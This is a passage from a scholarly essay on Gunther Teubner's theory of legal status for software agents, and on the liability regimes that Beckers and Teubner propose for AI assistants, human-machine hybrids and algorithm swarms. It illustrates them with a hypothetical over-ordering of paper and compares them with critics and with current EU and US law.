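The unions also raise the objection that institutions do not build their actors in isolation. Lawmakers had some reason to recognise unions because unions were already powerful in politics. Law also influences other institutions, as when a bank consults the commercial register before it lends to a company. Teubner can grant this, but he replies that outside pressure is not enough, because each institution still has to recognise the new actor by its own tests and may take decades to do so.

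This reply shows that the answers can differ, but it is less convincing on whether they stay different. In the German version, as Augsberg quotes it, Teubner gives law the special task of stabilising the fragile existence of non-human persons. If other institutions rely on law for that, their answers will tend to follow law's. Few banks today, for example, would lend to an unregistered company. The many collectives would then be less equal than the thesis suggests.

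Teubner wants the law to replace the choice between person and non-person with degrees of legal status. He writes that it should grant partial and highly specialised capacities and adjust the distribution of risk to each context. Lawyers can build on distinctions they already make between interests and rights, limited and full capacity, and agents and trustees. A program, for example, might have only the power to conclude contracts for somebody else.

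None of this requires Günther's logic. Statements relative to an institution are enough, as they were for the shepherd and the haulier. The degrees of legal status are lists of powers, each of which an entity either has or lacks. They are not values between yes and no, which Günther refused to accept as a model for his own third value. The thesis does depend on Luhmann's sociology, particularly the claim that no function system's code outranks the others. A rejection value might help only in the laboratory, where the computer scientist leaves aside the question "actor or not?" instead of answering it, but Teubner does not pursue that possibility.

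### Whom the status protects

Teubner ends his argument by distinguishing animals from electronic agents, which he has so far treated together. Rights for animals are defensive, bringing them into society to protect them from it. Legal status for electronic agents creates new centres of action, above all in the economy, and society then needs protection from them. In *Digital Personhood*, Teubner (2018) later made the risk from software's own decisions a starting point for his liability proposals.

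The contrast exposes a weakness in his first thesis. Coping with uncertainty explains very well why a clerk would personify a purchasing program, but much less well why a court should recognise the rights of an ape. The researcher who keeps the ape in a cage may understand its behaviour perfectly well, and the right is meant to restrain the researcher. The two cases therefore share a legal form and a theory of attribution, but not a motive. The protection may also be weak. Teubner notes that many authors regard constitutional provisions for animals as symbolic legislation with minimal practical effect.

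The contrast also does not follow from what animals and programs are. At Autun, the same legal status allowed the court to charge the rats with a felony and gave them a lawyer, who got them off. Courts often put pigs tried for murder in the same prisons as human criminals before executing them, so legal status did not protect these pigs from society at all.

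## Separate legal statuses for AI, 2018–2026

Teubner's 2007 lecture recommended degrees of legal status without settling which program should get which powers. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital Legal Subjects?"), Teubner (2018) answers that question by distinguishing three risks of harm from software. The autonomy risk is that a program may make a decision nobody could predict. The association risk is that a program may work so closely with people that nobody can separate their contributions. The network risk arises when many programs react to each other without human involvement. He proposes a separate legal status for each risk, none of which is full personhood.

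Teubner proposed partial legal capacity for programs that make decisions on their own. Such a program could conclude contracts for its user, and if a court found that the program itself had breached a duty, the user would have to pay. Where people and software are hard to tell apart, the association of the two would be the contracting party. Where many programs interact, the law would define a "risk pool" to pay for the damage instead of identifying an actor.

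Teubner (2019), in a shorter version of *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, adds a legal test for autonomy. Software acts autonomously if it has to choose between alternatives, weighs several criteria in doing so, and its programmer can neither predict the choice nor explain it afterwards, but only correct it. This is stricter than the 2007 test, which any program that picked among offers could pass. Oddly, a program could lose its legal capacity because engineers had learned to explain it, even if its behavior had not changed.

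Anna Beckers, a private law scholar at Maastricht, developed the scheme with Teubner in the book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021). Their *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) states the rules one by one. The three solutions of 2018 had given limited personhood to a program, an association and a pool, but by 2023 the only algorithm to receive it was one acting as somebody's assistant. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, Beckers and Teubner still defend the idea that people and software can form a collective actor. For liability, however, they now prefer to treat the software as one node in a network whose other members pay. This makes sense because most such associations have no name or money of their own.

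### An order for 40,000 reams

Suppose a schoolbook publisher pays a purchasing firm to keep it stocked with paper. The firm leaves the ordering to an AI agent, which weighs price, delivery time and storage costs. The publisher needs 4,000 reams, and the agent orders 40,000 at €4.05 each. The order is valid, so the mill gets its money. The publisher resells the 36,000 spare reams at €2.05 and loses €72,000.

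If the agent worked alone, Beckers and Teubner would apply principal-agent liability. This requires that the firm delegated a task involving autonomous decisions, that the agent's order breached a duty of care, that no programmer could have foreseen or explained the order, and that the order caused the loss. The firm then pays the full €72,000, even if all its employees were careful, because it chose to delegate the decision and so took on the risk. The company that built the agent pays nothing under this rule, but it is still subject to product liability law. Beckers and Teubner reason the same way about a Hong Kong investor who sued a broker for $23 million after a trading program called K1 lost him money.

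Suppose that one of the firm's buyers spent a week working on the order with the agent. It drafted a forecast, she changed the delivery dates, it recalculated the quantities and she approved them. Each step looked reasonable, and nobody can trace the extra zero to either of them. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the order to the two together, as a hybrid, and apply what they call enterprise liability. The publisher would normally sue the agent's producer, as the hub of the network. The producer could recover part of the money from the other participants, according to how much each benefits from the network and controls it. If a court put the purchasing firm's share at 40%, the firm would pay €28,800 instead of €72,000. The human members of the hybrid are also liable under the rule, so the buyer herself might owe something.

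This gives the firm a bad incentive. It would pay less if its staff worked closely with the agent and kept poor records of who had decided what.

In a third version, the agent orders the correct 4,000 reams, but dozens of other buyers use similar agents, and each agent treats the others' orders as a sign of shortage. The price triples to €12.15 within an hour, and the publisher pays €32,400 too much. Beckers and Teubner would have an industry fund pay for such losses, because there is no individual or association to blame. Companies would finance the fund according to their market share, and a regulator would run it and could make companies slow down or switch off their systems. Their model for the fund is the Superfund, the American scheme for cleaning up polluted sites, and their example is the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market.

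However, the fund would pay only if the programs had together breached a duty, since Beckers and Teubner do not want to insure traders against ordinary volatility. Financial markets have detailed trading rules that a swarm of programs might break, but the paper trade has few, so the publisher could easily get nothing.

A court would try the three regimes in a fixed order, starting with principal-agent liability and ending with the fund. This order helps only if the court can tell which situation it is dealing with. García-Micó (2023), reviewing the book, uses Google Autocomplete to illustrate interconnected algorithms, while Beckers and Teubner cite it as a case of digital assistance. If specialists disagree about such a familiar program, litigants will too, because the classification determines who pays.

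### Liability without a digital person

In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, the legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019) considers partial legal capacity for software neither necessary nor suitable. She argues that the law can make somebody pay for a machine's mistake without asking whether the machine is a legal subject. Product liability applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, and no manufacturer gains legal capacity by being liable. The fact that something communicates or forms a social system also does not mean that it should have rights or duties. If it did, Auer writes, ecosystems and communities of plants and animals should have them too, and she would personally rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats than to software.

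Auer also rejects Teubner's test. She argues that decisions under uncertainty are a technical risk that also occurs in road traffic and in planning buildings, whereas autonomy in private law means the ability to shape one's own affairs by legal means. She slightly misreports the test, though her objection doesn't depend on this. She describes the decisions as impossible to correct afterwards, but Teubner says that the programmer can only correct them afterwards.

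Teubner has a good argument from equal treatment. If the purchasing firm had left the order to a human employee, section 278 of the German Civil Code would have made the firm liable for the employee's mistake. It would be strange if the firm could escape liability by giving the same job to software. Auer replies that the comparison fails because an employee who might have to reimburse the employer has a reason to be careful, and software has none. Her reply is incomplete, because the rule also gives the employer a reason to be careful in deciding whether to use the software and how closely to watch it. Still, equal treatment only shows that the firm should be liable. A legislature could provide in one sentence that firms are liable for their software as they are for their staff, without making the software a person.

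The two also disagree about how much damage goes uncompensated. The publisher's description of Beckers and Teubner's *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, the revised German edition of their book, says that under current law nobody is liable for an AI's errors if the people involved took care. Auer answers that the law deliberately leaves most accidental losses with the people who suffer them, and that courts will demand more care as software becomes more complex. In the paper example, a careful firm would have capped the agent's orders at perhaps 5,000 reams, and a court could well find the firm at fault for not setting a cap. Only errors that no reasonable precaution would have caught would then go uncompensated. Neither side estimates how common these are, so it is hard to say whether Teubner's remedy is worth its complexity.

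Other opponents object to AI persons on principle. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) argues that corporations consist at least partly of living human beings, whereas AI consists of the processed residue of what people have said and made. Teubner had rejected this premise about corporations in 2019, arguing that a corporation as a social actor is a chain of communications, not a group of people. Ordinary law gives him some support, since a foundation is a legal person without members. But a foundation has trustees whom a judge can question, and granting software partial legal capacity would not give it trustees.

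### Whether software takes part in communication

Teubner uses Luhmann's concept of communication to argue that software can be an actor in society. He holds that an answer from a software agent counts as communication if people can understand it as an utterance containing information. He concludes that people and algorithms form a genuine but lopsided social system.

Teubner and Beckers rely on Elena Esposito's idea of artificial communication. In her account, an algorithm can give a useful reply that it does not understand, because it learns from what people have written and clicked. This suits Teubner because it removes the question of machine minds from the dispute. The mill only needs to treat the agent's message as an order, whether or not the agent knows what paper is. Esposito's idea does not settle the legal question, though, because a partner in communication need not have legal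 powers.

Systems theorists have since applied Luhmann's vocabulary to language models. Kim (2025), in *Exploring Generative AI-User Interactions through Self-Programming and Structural Coupling*, describes generative AI and its users as structurally coupled. Beckers and Teubner use the same term for society's contact with swarms of algorithms, which they contrast with the two-way communication between a person and a digital assistant. The descriptions are compatible, since Luhmann thought that minds and conversations were also coupled. But a theory that can describe a chatbot as either coupled to its user or communicating with them gives a court little help in choosing a legal regime.

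Langford's *Between social science and cognitive science* (2025) traces Teubner's theory through Luhmann's use of autopoiesis to Maturana and his fellow biologist Francisco Varela, and notes that Maturana had reservations about extending the concept to social systems. More important for liability, Langford describes the legal personality of AI as a corollary of the type of liability that suits each risk. On that reading, the status follows from the liability rule. Teubner argues instead that people already treat software as an actor and that the law must recognise this before it can assign liability properly. If Langford is right about the order, the status is little more than a name for the liability rule, and Auer can reasonably ask why anyone needs it.

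### Partial status in ordinary law

Lawyers recognised limited forms of legal status long before Luhmann. *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (Gruber 2014) gives German examples. An unborn child can inherit and later claim damages for an injury suffered in the womb. The owners of flats in one building form an association that has legal capacity for some purposes. Partnerships did business under their own names and addresses long before legislators and courts recognised them as partial legal subjects. Gruber concludes that legal capacity takes many forms and that new ones can appear when technology creates a need for them.

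Gruber also describes a contrasting case, in which a woman used her husband's eBay account to sell a necklace with a misspelled reference to Cartier. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice treated the husband as if he had offered it himself, because he had not kept his password safe. Gruber presents such rulings as new ways of attributing action. They are also evidence that courts don't need to create a new legal subject to attribute an act to someone who did not perform it.

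Several proposals for AI build on ordinary partial status. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, recommends partial legal capacity as a status halfway between objects and human-like subjects. Koops and colleagues would first extend existing law and later combine limited personhood with strict liability (liability without fault). Teubner disagrees with the second step because strict liability covers the lawful use of dangerous things, and he thinks the danger with software lies in wrongful decisions. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial losses like the publisher's.

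Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) treats personhood as a bundle of separate elements and examines AI in three contexts: whether it matters for its own sake, whether it can be responsible and whether it can take part in commerce. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes personhood as a bundle of obligations, covering both rights and responsibilities, that societies can separate and assign as practical problems require. For example, a society could let others contract with an AI and sanction it without settling whether it is conscious. Both works make their case without drawing on Günther or Luhmann.

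Beckers and Teubner would say that such lists give no basis for choosing among the statuses. They look for one in "socio-digital institutions", settled expectations about how software behaves in a particular kind of use. The partnerships support this approach, because the law followed business practice. But Leibo and colleagues also have a basis, since they choose a status for the problem it is supposed to solve. A legislator would probably find that easier to apply.

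Beckers and Teubner also proposed a different kind of plurality. They repeat the older thesis that each social context has its own criteria of personhood, but they never use the word polycontexturality, and their three regimes all belong to law. The regimes cover different uses of software, as an assistant, a hybrid or a swarm. A single legal system can have a rule for each, just as it has one rule for an unborn child's inheritance and another for its injuries.

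### Current rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, so it would not help the publisher, a company. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

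In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a computer system cannot be the author of a picture, because the copyright statute requires a human author. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to both AI and animals. Teubner had paired software with animals to argue the opposite. *Freedom of Expression in the Age of AI*, an analysis of early German case law, finds that courts judge automatically generated content by the traditional standards for free expression, while liability moves from the content itself to duties of safety and control.

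| Area of law | Question | How AI counts | Who answers or owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Did a defective product harm someone? | As a product | The manufacturer and, in some cases, others in the supply chain |
| US copyright | Who wrote or made this? | Not as an author | A human author, or nobody |
| Idaho and Utah statutes | Can AI be a legal person? | Not as a person | People and organisations |
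| US electronic contracting | Is there a contract? | As an "electronic agent" | The party using it |
| German law on generated content | Is the content lawful, and who is liable? | As a source of content judged by ordinary standards | The operator, increasingly for safety and control |

None of these legislatures or courts invokes polycontexturality, so finding it in their rules is the reader's interpretation. That interpretation fits in one respect, because the same program can be a product under one rule and an electronic agent under another, and no court needs to decide which it really is. Idaho and Utah have the electronic contracting rule even though they ban AI personhood.

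But a simpler explanation, that software never has rights or duties of its own, fits the table at least as well. Teubner's theory predicts that some institutions will treat software as an actor in its own right. Only the contracting rule comes close to doing this, and its drafters attributed the intention behind the contract to people. *AI as Legal Persons* (Novelli, Floridi and colleagues, 2024), a chapter that Teubner co-wrote, concedes that current regulation generally resists AI personhood and that courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation. Beckers and Teubner are more hopeful, pointing out that courts have recognised human associations on their own initiative before.

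There might be more support for the theory outside the law, where a company's staff may well treat an agent as a colleague responsible for its own mistakes. But that would be evidence about how people talk at work, and such talk is also consistent with ordinary context-dependent status.

### Two attributions of one act

Different attributions of the same act can each be right by the standards of those who make them, and they can coexist as long as nobody has to choose between them. After the order for 40,000 reams, the publisher's managers may blame the agent and refuse to use it again. The engineers who built it may trace the order to a wrong figure for storage space, and so see it as caused by that figure rather than decided by the agent. A court may hold the purchasing firm liable.

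A conflict arises when one of them needs another's answer. Suppose the firm's insurance covers "technical faults" but not "business decisions". The engineers report a fault, while a court applying principal-agent liability finds that the agent made a wrongful decision. The insurer can't both pay and refuse to pay the same €72,000. In practice, it will interpret its own policy, and if the firm sues, a judge will decide what the policy means. The judge's ruling settles who gets the money because the state enforces it, but the engineers need not change their report.

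Beckers and Teubner's order of priority applies to such conflicts within the law. For conflicts between law and other domains, they rely on socio-digital institutions, where legal, economic, political and technical expectations meet. These institutions serve some of the functions that Günther gave to the third contexture. But Beckers and Teubner say it is often difficult to tell which system an expectation in such an institution belongs to. That is probably true of the insurance policy, whose wording is at once a legal term, a pricing decision and a claim about machines. This difficulty is awkward for a theory of closed domains, because the insurer and the firm have to settle their dispute where the domains are hardest to separate.
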